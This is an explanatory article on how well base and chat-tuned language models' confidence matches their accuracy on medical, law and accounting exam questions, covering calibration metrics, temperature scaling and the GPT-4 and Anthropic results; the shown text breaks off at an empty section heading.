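# Calibration of base and chat-tuned language models on medical, bar-exam and finance questions

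## What calibration means and how it is measured on exam questions

Calibration is how closely a language model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct. If a well-calibrated model answers a set of exam questions with 80% confidence, about 80% of those answers will be correct. If only 60% are correct, the model is overconfident, and if 95% are correct, it is underconfident.

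Calibration matters most where the reader cannot easily check the answer, as with a drug dosage or a rule of evidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one model's confidence is lower on the 10% of answers it gets wrong, users have a warning that they don't get if the other's confidence is the same for every answer.

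### Base models and chat-tuned models

Developers train a chat assistant in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they train a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In the second phase, they train the base model further on instructions paired with suitable responses (instruction tuning), on human judgements about which response is better (preference training), or on both. The best-known kind of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to give answers that a learned model of human preferences scores highly. The second phase produces a chat-tuned model, which papers also call "post-trained", "aligned" or "instruct".

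Measuring how chat tuning changes a model's confidence requires testing a base model and the chat-tuned model made from it on the same questions. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares the pretrained Llama-3-8B with the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B. Anyone can make this kind of comparison if the developer publishes the weights of both models. Otherwise, researchers need special access. Nori, King and colleagues (2023) obtained it for GPT-4's base model in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*; four of the five worked at Microsoft and one at OpenAI.

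Developers rarely publish the comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked technical reports and model cards for nine recent model families, from GPT-5.5 to OLMo 3, and found no calibration results, though they offer this as an illustration and not a full survey. They name one exception, OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which plots calibration before and after post-training.

### Reading a confidence from a multiple-choice question

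The usual recipe appears in Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, the paper that introduced the MMLU test. The prompt announces multiple-choice questions on some subject. It may then show up to five solved examples ("five-shot") or none ("zero-shot"). The question follows with its lettered options, and the prompt ends on the word "Answer:". At that point the model assigns a score, called a logit, to every token that could come next. The researcher keeps the scores of the answer letters, $z_A$ to $z_D$, and rescales them so that they sum to 1, with a formula called the softmax:

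$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The option probabilities are the softmax of the model's scores for the four answer letters. The letter with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence. For example, if A, B, C and D have scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, their option probabilities are 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04, so the model answers A with confidence 0.81.

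Nori and colleagues used OpenAI's API to add 25 to the score of every answer letter, so that the model would produce only valid letters. Adding the same amount to every letter does not change how they compare with one another, because the amount cancels out of the formula above.

When confidence is the largest probability a model assigns to any answer option, it cannot fall below 0.25 with four options or 0.20 with five. A model that guesses blindly among four options and reports 0.25 each time is perfectly calibrated.

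The measurement also depends on seemingly trivial formatting details. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) reports a test that replaced the letters A to D on MMLU with other symbols. The base model Llama-2-7b fell from about 42% correct to 26%, barely above chance, while its chat-tuned version fell only from 46% to 41%. The base model also lost more in the other three model pairs tested, though a second set of symbols reversed this pattern for the largest pair. These figures measure accuracy, not calibration. But if changing the symbols can affect one model in a pair more than the other, a comparison made in a single format may partly reflect the format.

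People who use a chat assistant see only its text, not these probabilities, so researchers also ask models to state how sure they are, as a percentage or a phrase. This is called stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can be well calibrated on either its probabilities or its stated confidence and badly calibrated on the other.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

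A model is perfectly calibrated when, for every confidence level γ, a fraction γ of the answers it gives at that level are right. An exam yields too few answers at any exact confidence level, such as 0.813, to check this directly, so researchers sort the answers into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. Points on the diagonal indicate perfect calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence.

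Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average distance between confidence and accuracy, weighted by how many answers fall in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$.

A model might answer 100 questions, 60 with confidence 0.95 and 40 with confidence 0.65. If it gets 48 of the 60 right (80%) and 24 of the 40 right (60%), the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, which some papers would report as 11 percentage points.

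A cruder check compares average confidence with overall accuracy. In the example these are 0.83 and 0.72, and the difference of 0.11 matches the ECE only because the model is overconfident in both bins. If 32 of the forty less confident answers had been right instead of 24, the model would be underconfident by 0.15 in that bin and overconfident by 0.15 in the other. Its ECE would then be 0.15, but average confidence and accuracy would differ by only 0.03. This also shows how much ECE depends on the bins, since putting all hundred answers in one bin would give an ECE of 0.03.

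Hendrycks and colleagues used the cruder check on GPT-3, comparing its average confidence with its accuracy in each subject. The two differed by up to 24 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, and by up to 14 when it did. When asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, GPT-3 answered 23 with 97.5% confidence (the right answer is 46, or 23 pairs). GPT-3 was a base model, so pretraining alone does not guarantee good calibration.

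ECE is also inflated on short tests, because it adds up absolute distances and so chance deviations in the bins never cancel. MMLU's Professional Medicine subject has 272 test questions. If a perfectly calibrated model spread its answers evenly over the eight bins that four-option questions can reach, with 34 answers in each, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.06. On a set of 4,000 questions, the same model would have an ECE between 0.01 and 0.02. Real models tend to bunch their answers at high confidence, where chance inflates ECE less, but a difference of a few hundredths on one small subject is still weak evidence of a real difference in calibration.

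### Accuracy, the Brier score and ranking

A model's accuracy does not determine its calibration. The model in the worked example got 72 of 100 questions right and had an ECE of 0.11. A second model with the same 72 right answers, but a confidence of 0.72 on every question, has an ECE of zero. A third model that gets 90 right and is 100% confident on every question is the most accurate of the three, but its ECE is 0.10. These numbers are invented, but *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that miscalibration in neural networks could grow even as their classification errors fell.

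The second model also shows how ECE can flatter. A flat 0.72 on everything gives no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The worked example scores 0.207, and the model that reports 0.72 for every answer scores 0.202. If the first model instead reported 0.80 and 0.60 for its two groups of answers, matching its real accuracy in each, its score would drop to 0.192. ECE is zero in both of the last two cases, so it can't distinguish them. However, the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, so a chat-tuned model can score better just by answering more questions correctly.

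Some studies report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the worked example reaches 0.62. Because the AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence, a model can have a good AUROC even if every one of its confidence figures is far too high.

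### Temperature scaling and the calibration gap

Temperature scaling is a simple fix for a model that is overconfident in a regular way. It divides all the scores by one positive number, the temperature τ, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. With τ = 2, the scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 from the earlier example become 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the confidence in A falls from 0.81 to 0.55. Accuracy does not change, because dividing by a positive number cannot change which score is largest, so A remains the answer.

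In standard temperature scaling, researchers choose the temperature on questions whose answers they know and then apply it to new ones. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found this to be the simplest and fastest of the methods compared, and often the most effective. The method also helps show how post-training changed a model's scores. If a single temperature restores the chat-tuned model's calibration, post-training has mostly stretched the scores by a uniform factor. If a large calibration error remains, the change was less uniform.

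The calibration gap, used to assess the effect of chat tuning, is the ECE of the chat-tuned model minus the ECE of its base model on the same questions. If the worked example came from a chat-tuned model whose base model had an ECE of 0.03, the gap would be 0.08. A positive gap means that the chat-tuned model is worse calibrated. A chat-tuned model's ECE alone does not show whether its base model was better calibrated. Subtracting figures from different papers is unreliable because the bins, prompts and questions may differ. The two models in a pair may also differ in accuracy, and ECE tends to vary with the difficulty of the questions.

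### The question sets

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of exam collections.

| Question set | Origin | Questions | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 57 subjects | Practice questions and course material from free online sources | 14,042 in the test portion | 4 |
| MMLU Professional Law | Torts, contracts, property, evidence, criminal law | 1,534 | 4 |
| MMLU Professional Medicine | US medical licensing questions | 272 | 4 |
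| MMLU Professional Accounting | Auditing, reporting, regulation, valuation | 282 | 4 |
| MedMCQA | Past and mock Indian medical entrance exams | 4,183 (development) and 6,150 (test) | 4 |
| MedQA, US part | US medical licensing questions, unofficial source | 1,273 in the test portion | 5, or 4 in a simplified version |
| US licensing self-assessments | Official practice material, sold to candidates | 2,173 | 4 to 6 in published examples |
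| US licensing sample exam | Official practice material, free | 376 | 4 to 6 in published examples |

Researchers usually test on only a small part of MedMCQA. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) reports that the full set has more than 194,000 questions on 21 medical subjects, from two exams that Indian doctors take for postgraduate places. MedQA also has Chinese and Taiwanese parts, with 3,426 and 1,413 test questions. The official US material comes from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which runs the licensing exam. Nori and colleagues bought the self-assessments, which are less likely to be in a model's training text because they are behind a paywall. About one in seven questions in this material refers to a picture or chart that a text-only model doesn't receive.

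The main resource for law is MMLU's Professional Law subject. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it alongside the multistate bar exam, the multiple-choice test that prospective lawyers take in most US states, and say that fewer than 5,000 questions from that exam are available. *ARB* (2023), a benchmark of advanced reasoning problems, includes a separate practice bar exam covering most major areas of US law. There is even less material for finance, since none of MMLU's 57 subjects is specifically about finance and the closest is Professional Accounting, with 282 questions.

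The answer keys are not fully reliable either. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts recheck 100 questions from each subject and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error, such as a wrong key, an unclear question or more than one right option. In Professional Law the rate was above 10%. The law and accounting questions also assume US rules without saying so. A model that confidently gives the true answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Some models matched the key at least as often on the faulty law questions as on the sound ones, which Gema and colleagues take as possible evidence that the models had memorised them.

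*When Benchmarks are Targets* reports that D is the correct option for 122 of the 272 questions in Professional Medicine. A model that always answered D would score 45%, so a bias towards that letter can be mistaken for medical knowledge.

MMLU, which researchers often use as a general-knowledge baseline for judging results in medicine or law, is itself partly a professional exam. Law, medicine and accounting together make up 2,088 of its 14,042 test questions, or 14.9%, and law alone makes up 10.9%. (The original paper gives a test total of 14,079, which barely changes the share.) The professional share rises to 20.7% if medicine includes all six subjects that Nori and colleagues counted as medical, among them anatomy and clinical knowledge. If a study averages over subjects instead of questions, the three professional subjects make up only 5.3% of the score, because each of the 57 subjects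 counts equally.

An overall MMLU figure is therefore not a clean baseline for a professional one. If the calibration gap were larger on law questions, those questions would also raise the MMLU average, making the difference between the two figures look smaller than it is. Removing the three professional subjects first would give a cleaner comparison and leave 11,954 questions.

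## The first comparisons: Anthropic's 2022 test and the GPT-4 plots of March 2023

Two developers made the earliest comparisons, using their own models. Anthropic ran a short side experiment in 2022 as part of a study of base models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with two calibration plots, one from before post-training and one from after.

### Anthropic's base models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They measured the probability each model gave to each lettered answer on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and several other collections. The largest was BIG-bench, which has varied tasks from many contributors. The others included TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions),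 QuALITY (reading comprehension) and LogiQA (logical reasoning).

Their bins each held the same number of predictions, instead of covering equal ranges of confidence. Their plots included the probability of every answer option, while their ECE used only that of the most likely option. A question with option probabilities of 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04 therefore contributes four predictions to the plot but only the 0.81 to the ECE calculation.

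The largest models were well calibrated on these collections, even on LogiQA, which was hard for language models of the time. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt contained five solved examples instead of none. For MMLU, the researchers drew those examples at random from the whole test, so a medical question might follow solved questions on history or physics.

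Model size alone cannot explain calibration. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was larger than any of these models, but Hendrycks and colleagues had found it badly calibrated in some MMLU subjects. The small number of questions per subject may account for part of the measured miscalibration.

Kadavath and colleagues document the trend with size but do not establish its cause. Larger models also answer more questions correctly, but that may not explain the trend, because the researchers found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-bench tasks.

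A later theoretical argument looks instead at what pretraining rewards. During pretraining the network adjusts its parameters to lower a loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the real text:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat p(x)]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ is the model's distribution. This loss penalises overconfidence. Suppose there are two possible continuations, and the one the model rates more likely is correct 70% of the time. If the model gives that continuation a probability of 0.9, its average loss is 0.76. A probability of 0.7 gives the minimum average loss, 0.61.

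Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalise this. They take all the responses to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those probabilities by a factor $s$, and rescale so that everything still sums to 1. They then ask how fast the loss changes as $s$ moves away from 1. The answer is

$$\delta = |\hat p(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|$$

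where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses above the threshold. So δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives those responses and the share they really have in the training distribution. If δ is not zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, and training still has something to gain. A model flexible enough to carry out such a rescaling should therefore end pretraining with a small δ.

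That condition may partly explain why larger models did better, since a small network has less capacity to make the correction. But Kalai and colleagues note that δ tests calibration at a single threshold and is weaker than ECE. Their argument also concerns text like the training text, and exam questions with lettered options are a rather unusual kind of text.

Question format strongly affected the results of Anthropic's tests. Kadavath and colleagues would not expect good calibration if the model could not see the options before answering, because probability would be spread over different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and showing it twenty solved examples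 did not help.

This limits what we can infer from good calibration on a multiple-choice exam, because a model only has to weigh the given options against one another, which is easier than recognising that all of them are wrong. The researchers also showed the models one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true or false. The largest model was again well calibrated, except near the two ends of the probability scale, where it was overconfident.

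### One temperature for the chat-tuned models

Almost all of the paper concerns base models. In what they call a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested chat-tuned models that Anthropic had trained from the same base models, using RLHF to make them helpful and harmless. These models' option probabilities, read in the same way, looked very miscalibrated.

This did not surprise the researchers. Reinforcement learning, they write, tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward. (Tests on open-weight models, where researchers can examine each training step, give a fuller account of why tuning raises confidence.)

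They then applied temperature scaling, with a temperature of 2.5. For example, if a model gives one option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, this scaling lowers the 0.97 to 0.68 and raises each 0.01 to 0.11.

The correction largely repaired calibration on three evaluations, using the same temperature for all of them. Had each evaluation needed its own temperature, a user would have had to collect solved questions for every new kind of exam before trusting the model's probabilities. The shared value also suggests that tuning had sharpened the scores by roughly the same factor on all three, and that much of the base model's information about its own uncertainty remained. Anthropic had seen something similar in an earlier test of gender bias, where its RLHF models scored much like a base model running at a lower temperature.

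The researchers warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot undo. They claim only that the result offers hope that good calibration can survive some forms of tuning. Three evaluations of one company's 2022 models can't support much more than that, and developers have changed their post-training methods a good deal since.

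### The two GPT-4 plots

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers calibration in only a few sentences, in a section on the model's limitations. The report describes the pretrained model as "highly calibrated" and adds that post-training reduces calibration. Two side-by-side plots support this by showing the base and post-trained models' calibration on the same subset of MMLU.

For every question, OpenAI took the log-probability the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D. It sorted these values into bins and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. Each question therefore contributes four predictions, as in Anthropic's plots, and an option given a 5% chance counts as much as one given 95%.

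The base model's results lie almost on the diagonal across the whole range. The post-trained model's results are fairly close to it for options that the model gives a probability between 10% and 40%. Between 60% and 90% they fall well below it, so those options are right much less often than the model's probabilities imply. The ECE on the plots rises about tenfold, from a very low 0.007 for the base model to 0.074 for the post-trained model, a calibration gap of 0.067.

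Including all four options changes how to read both the curves and the numbers. The four probabilities for each question add up to 1, and exactly one option is right, so across the test the average probability is 0.25 and 25% of the options are right, however badly calibrated the model is. If the options the model favours are right less often than it predicts, the others must be right more often than it predicts, by the same total amount.

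A made-up case shows the effect on ECE. Suppose that on every question the four options have true chances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, that the base model's probabilities match them exactly, and that tuning doubles all the scores before the softmax. The probabilities become 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. The model's probability for its chosen answer is then 0.13 too high, which is its ECE if the researcher counts only chosen answers. The error averaged over all four options is 0.07.

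So the ECE over all options is about half the ordinary ECE in this case. If OpenAI calculated its figures from the same bins as its plots, and if the post-trained GPT-4 was consistently overconfident, its chosen answers may have been overconfident by about 15 percentage points. This conversion is rough, but it means that 0.074 is not directly comparable with figures from studies that count only the chosen answer.

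### Exam scores before and after RLHF

A model could become overconfident because its confidence rises or because its accuracy falls. A separate table in the report compares the accuracy of the two models. On the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concludes that post-training does not substantially change what the model can do.

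| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Base model | RLHF model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 77.9% | 74.7% | −3.2 |
| LSAT (US law school admission) | 67.0% | 72.0% | +5.0 |
| AP Macroeconomics | 83.3% | 76.7% | −6.6 |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% | −13.3 |
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% | +13.4 |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics contest) | 20.0% | 32.0% | +12.0 |
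| Average of all 28 exams | 73.7% | 74.0% | +0.3 |

The averages are nearly equal, but scores on individual exams moved a lot in both directions. The RLHF model did better on 13 exams and worse on 15. The largest gain and the largest drop were in microeconomics and chemistry, both from the Advanced Placement courses that US high-school students take. Many of these exams are short, so some of the movement is probably chance. For example, the AMC 12 has 25 questions, so its rise of 12 percentage points is only three more right answers.

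The only medical exam among the 28 is the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program, which is practice material for doctors in internal medicine. The RLHF model scored about three points lower on it than the base model. The list has no bar exam. The LSAT is the closest, but it tests reading and reasoning and requires no knowledge of law. The list also has no finance or accounting exam, only the two economics exams.

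The report's bar-exam score, 298 out of 400 and around the top tenth of candidates, comes from the RLHF model alone. Researchers at Casetext, a legal technology company, and Stanford's CodeX centre ran the exam for OpenAI. The published results include no bar-exam score or calibration curve for the base model.

The table makes it unlikely that a general loss of knowledge caused the overconfidence in the plots, but does not rule it out, because the exams and the plots used different methods. For the exams, the prompt contained worked solutions to similar questions, and the model wrote an explanation before giving a letter. The plots use the probabilities of the letters themselves. A model could keep the same exam score with written reasoning and still become more or less accurate at picking a letter immediately. OpenAI's headline MMLU score of 86.4% does not resolve this, because it is for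 the base model and is reported without an RLHF score for comparison.

### What the plots leave out

The plots pool all their questions, so they can't show whether the gap is larger in medicine or law than in history or physics. OpenAI calls the questions "a subset of the MMLU dataset" but doesn't name the subjects or say how many questions it used. The subset probably had more than a few hundred questions, because with so few, chance alone would usually push the ECE above 0.007. If OpenAI drew the questions at random from the whole test, about 15% came from professional law, medicine and accounting.

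The caption to the plots also omits the prompt, so it is unclear whether OpenAI included solved examples, as it did when it tested GPT-4 on standard benchmarks, or whether the post-trained model received the questions in the same form as the base model. Both choices could affect the size of the calibration gap between the two models. Anthropic's base models became better calibrated with solved examples, and a chat-tuned model may respond differently to a bare exam question than to one inside a conversation.

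The two plots show GPT-4 only before and after post-training. OpenAI withheld the details of its training method, so readers cannot tell how much each stage contributed to the change in calibration. The plots also do not show whether adjusting a single temperature would have corrected GPT-4's calibration, as it largely did for Anthropic's models. Readers cannot infer this from the reported ECE alone, because many different distortions could produce a value of 0.074.

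Some of the missing detail appeared the same month, when Nori and colleagues published calibration results for the GPT-4 pair on medical licensing questions.

### The dispute over what OpenAI had measured

The caption of the GPT-4 plots specifies log-probabilities, so the plots show the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options and contain no evidence about its stated confidence. Readers began arguing online about the plots soon after the release, and some thought OpenAI had asked GPT-4 how sure it was of its answers. If so, the plots would suggest that RLHF had taught the model to exaggerate its certainty to users, perhaps because human raters reward confident answers.

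People then debated whether the change was a fault at all. A base model's probability for the letter A is a forecast that A comes next in the text, which after a well-made exam question is close to a forecast that A is correct. A chat-tuned model is instead meant to produce the reply that people will rate most highly. If A has an 80% chance of being right, the model should answer A every time, not four times in five. A model that always did this would give one letter a probability of 1 on every question, and its ECE, counting only chosen answers, would equal its error rate. On this view, the plot shows only that a chat-tuned model's option probabilities no longer measure its uncertainty.

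Critics accepted the description but still saw a loss. When a model may answer only with a letter, they argued, the quality of the reply depends only on whether the letter is right. A reward that worked as a proper scoring rule, meaning one that is highest on average when the forecast matches the true probabilities, would have kept the letter probabilities calibrated. The reward in RLHF evidently did not work that way. Whatever the reason, tuning made those probabilities less useful for flagging doubtful answers.

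Another objection was that a policy of always giving the best answer does not explain why the post-trained model remains fairly well calibrated between 10% and 40% but goes so wrong between 60% and 90%. Partial sharpening would produce something like this pattern. In the made-up case above, doubling the scores did not change the probability of the option with a true chance of 0.3, because that value happened to be where sharpening neither raises nor lowers a probability. The effect is much larger for a clear favourite. If one option has a true chance of 0.5 and the other three share the rest equally, doubling the scores raises the favourite to 0.75, an error of 0.25, and lowers each of the others from 0.17 to 0.08. The error on the favourite is three times the error on any other option because the other three split the same total error equally.

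The shape of the GPT-4 curve roughly fits Kadavath and colleagues' explanation of their own tuned models, which was that reinforcement learning had made the probabilities more extreme but left them informative. Confirming this would require the underlying scores, which OpenAI did not publish.

### Later disclosures

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, reprinted the 2023 plots as evidence that base models are often calibrated and that post-trained models may not be. They did not use plots of a newer model. Their caption describes the two plots as GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, which is more specific than the original wording, "pre-trained" and "post-trained".

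Developers often report how frequently newer models give wrong answers, but not how confident the models were. In February 2025, OpenAI released a system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025). Its hallucination test uses PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people, to compare GPT-4.5 with two other post-trained models, GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4.5 had an accuracy of 0.78 and a hallucination rate of 0.19, against 0.55 and 0.20 for o1. Neither measure uses the model's probabilities, and the comparison includes no base model, so these results don't show whether post-training changed GPT-4.5's calibration.

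Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's 2026 check of developers' documents also suggests this, though a newer pair of plots may exist outside their sample.

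## GPT-4 on medical licensing questions, March 2023

Nori and colleagues published their tests of GPT-4 on medical exam questions on 20 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released the model. They compared the accuracy of the base model with that of the released, chat-tuned model. Their calibration plot, however, compares the released model with GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT, and omits the base model. The paper therefore doesn't provide enough data to calculate how the base and chat-tuned versions of GPT-4 differ in calibration on medical questions.

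### The questions and the prompt

The official practice material follows the three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Step 1 covers core subjects such as pathology and physiology, Step 2 covers diagnosis and patient management, and Step 3 tests whether a doctor in training is ready to practise without supervision. Candidates need roughly 60% to pass. Of the 2,173 self-assessment questions, 1,197 are from Step 1, 800 from Step 2 and 176 from Step 3. The 376 sample questions are spread more evenly (119, 120 and 137, calculated from the published percentages).

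Nori and colleagues also tested both models on twelve public question sets: MedMCQA, four versions of MedQA, six medical subjects from MMLU, and PubMedQA, which has yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts.

The prompt is deliberately plain and follows the usual format, with an opening bracket after "Answer:" so that a letter is the natural next token. The five-shot version includes five solved questions chosen at random from the same question set. The model answers with a single token, so it cannot reason in writing first.

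The researchers added 25 to each letter's score, which multiplies its odds against any non-letter token by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, and in practice rules out everything but the letters. A chat-tuned model that would otherwise begin with "The answer is" therefore gives a letter and doesn't lose marks for its phrasing. However, the resulting confidence doesn't reflect how much probability the model originally gave to replies other than a bare letter.

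For chat models, the researchers rewrote the prompt as a conversation. It begins with a short instruction describing a helpful assistant that answers medical questions, followed by the question as a user message and the start of the assistant's reply, up to the opening bracket. The base model presumably received the same questions in the plain version, and this slight difference in format could account for some of the difference between the two models.

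### Accuracy before and after post-training

Nori and colleagues put the base model's advantage at 3 to 5 percentage points. The table shows seven of their fourteen question sets. For the two official sets, the base model's totals are averages of its scores on each step, weighted by the number of questions in that step.

| Question set | Base, five-shot | Released, five-shot | Change in points | Base, zero-shot | Released, zero-shot | Change in points |
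|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing self-assessments | 88.36% | 86.65% | −1.7 | 87.30% | 83.76% | −3.5 |
| US licensing sample exam | 88.03% | 86.70% | −1.3 | 88.56% | 84.31% | −4.3 |
| MedQA, US, four options | 86.10% | 81.38% | −4.7 | 84.45% | 78.87% | −5.6 |
| MedQA, US, five options | 82.25% | 78.63% | −3.6 | 81.38% | 74.71% | −6.7 |
| MedMCQA (development) | 73.66% | 72.36% | −1.3 | 73.42% | 69.52% | −3.9 |
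| MMLU Professional Medicine | 92.65% | 93.75% | +1.1 | 93.75% | 93.01% | −0.7 |
| MMLU College Medicine | 80.92% | 76.30% | −4.6 | 80.35% | 76.88% | −3.5 |

With five solved examples, the base model led on thirteen of the fourteen sets, but by 3 to 5 points on only seven of them. Its lead was less than 2 points on both official sets and on MedMCQA.

The exception is MMLU Professional Medicine, where the released model answered three more of the 272 questions correctly. Without examples in the prompt, the base model was ahead by two questions, so chance could easily explain both results.

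Solved examples helped the released model more than the base model. On the self-assessments, they raised the released model's score by 2.9 points and the base model's by 1.1. On the sample exam, the released model's score rose by 2.4 points, while the base model's fell slightly. Five random questions can't teach a model much medicine, but they show it what kind of answer to give, so some of the released model's shortfall probably comes from the bare question format rather than a loss of medical knowledge. Better examples, chosen by clinicians, did not close the rest of the gap. They raised the released model's score on four-option MedQA only from 81.38% to 82.33%.

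These accuracy losses could explain only a limited increase in overconfidence. If post-training had lowered accuracy but left average confidence unchanged, the difference between confidence and accuracy would have grown by the number of points lost, which on the self-assessments is 1.7 with examples and 3.5 without. Any larger increase would have to come from higher confidence.

GPT-4 also scored slightly lower after post-training on the only medical exam in OpenAI's own comparison, although its average over all the exams barely changed. Post-training may have lowered its scores slightly more in medicine than in other subjects, but a few points on one exam are weak evidence for that.

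### The calibration plot

Nori and colleagues plotted calibration on the two official question sets, using the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer as its confidence.

GPT-4 answered 93% of questions correctly in the bin where its average confidence was 0.96, so it was overconfident there by about 3 percentage points. At similar confidence, GPT-3.5 answered only 55% correctly and was overconfident by about 41 points.

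GPT-3.5 answered about 54% of all the official questions correctly with examples and 50% without, so its highest-confidence answers were hardly more reliable than its answers overall. Either it gave nearly every answer with very high confidence, or its confidence had little to do with whether it was right. Either way, a user could not have used high confidence to pick out the correct answers. GPT-4's confidence was more useful. About 7% of its answers in the 0.96 bin were wrong, compared with 13% to 16% of all its answers, depending on the prompt.

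Nori and colleagues suggest that calibration may improve with scale, as Kadavath and colleagues found for Anthropic's base models. GPT-4 was reportedly much larger than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI also trained it on more data and had not disclosed how the two models' post-training differed. Comparing the two models therefore can't separate the effects of size, data and post-training. It also can't show the effect of chat tuning, because GPT-3.5 is not GPT-4's base model.

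Some of the official questions refer to pictures or charts that GPT-4 could not see, which could affect its calibration curve. With five examples, GPT-4 got 69.75% of these questions right in the self-assessments, compared with 89.51% of the text-only questions. A well-calibrated model would be less confident when the picture is missing. The published result does not separate the two kinds of question, so it is unclear whether GPT-4's confidence fell along with its accuracy.

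Memorisation could also have affected the result. If the questions and answers were in its training data, GPT-4 could be both confident and right, which would make its calibration look better than it would be on new questions. The researchers tested for this by giving GPT-4 the first half of a text and checking how closely it reproduced the second half. It reproduced the text almost word for word 17% of the time on SQuAD 2.0, a public reading-comprehension set, but never reached a 50% match on the official medical questions. This method can miss text that was in the training data, but the self-assessments were also behind a paywall, so memorisation is unlikely to be the main reason for the good result.

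### What the result implies about the calibration gap

The 3-point error comes from a single bin, whereas the ECE of 0.074 on OpenAI's MMLU plot averages the errors over all bins, so comparing them doesn't show that chat tuning did less harm to calibration on medical questions. The post-trained model's worst errors on MMLU were at probabilities between 60% and 90%, and Nori and colleagues give no figures for that range. OpenAI also counted all four options for each question, not only the chosen answer.

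The published figure for the 0.96 bin is consistent with very different values of expected calibration error (ECE), as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 70% of GPT-4's answers were in that bin. Since its overall accuracy with examples in the prompt was about 86.7%, it would have been right on about 72% of the remaining answers. If its average confidence in those answers was also 72%, the ECE could be as low as 0.02. If that average was 85%, the ECE would be at least 0.06.

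How reliable the 3-point error is depends on the number of answers in the bin. With 1,500 answers, the standard error of the 93% would be about 0.7 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. With 100 answers, the standard error would be about 2.6 points, and GPT-4 could have been perfectly calibrated in that range. A model that gets 87% of questions right probably has many answers near the top of the scale, so 1,500 is more plausible than 100.

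The results give a rough upper limit on the calibration gap. The gap can't be larger than the released model's ECE, because the base model's ECE can't be negative. If the released model was overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Average confidence can't exceed 1, and accuracy on the official questions was 86.7% with examples and 83.8% without. Under that assumption, the gap is at most about 0.13 with examples and 0.16 without.

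There is no matching lower limit. The released model could have been better calibrated than the base model, for example if the base model was underconfident on these questions. That seems unlikely given the base model's ECE of 0.007 on MMLU, and a small positive gap is the most natural guess. But this guess depends on the base model being about as well calibrated in medicine as it was over a mixture of subjects, which a base-model curve would have tested.

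The paper also doesn't show whether the gap is larger in medicine than elsewhere. Nori and colleagues measured calibration only on medical questions, so they have no general-knowledge result from the same prompts and measure to compare.

### The missing base-model curve

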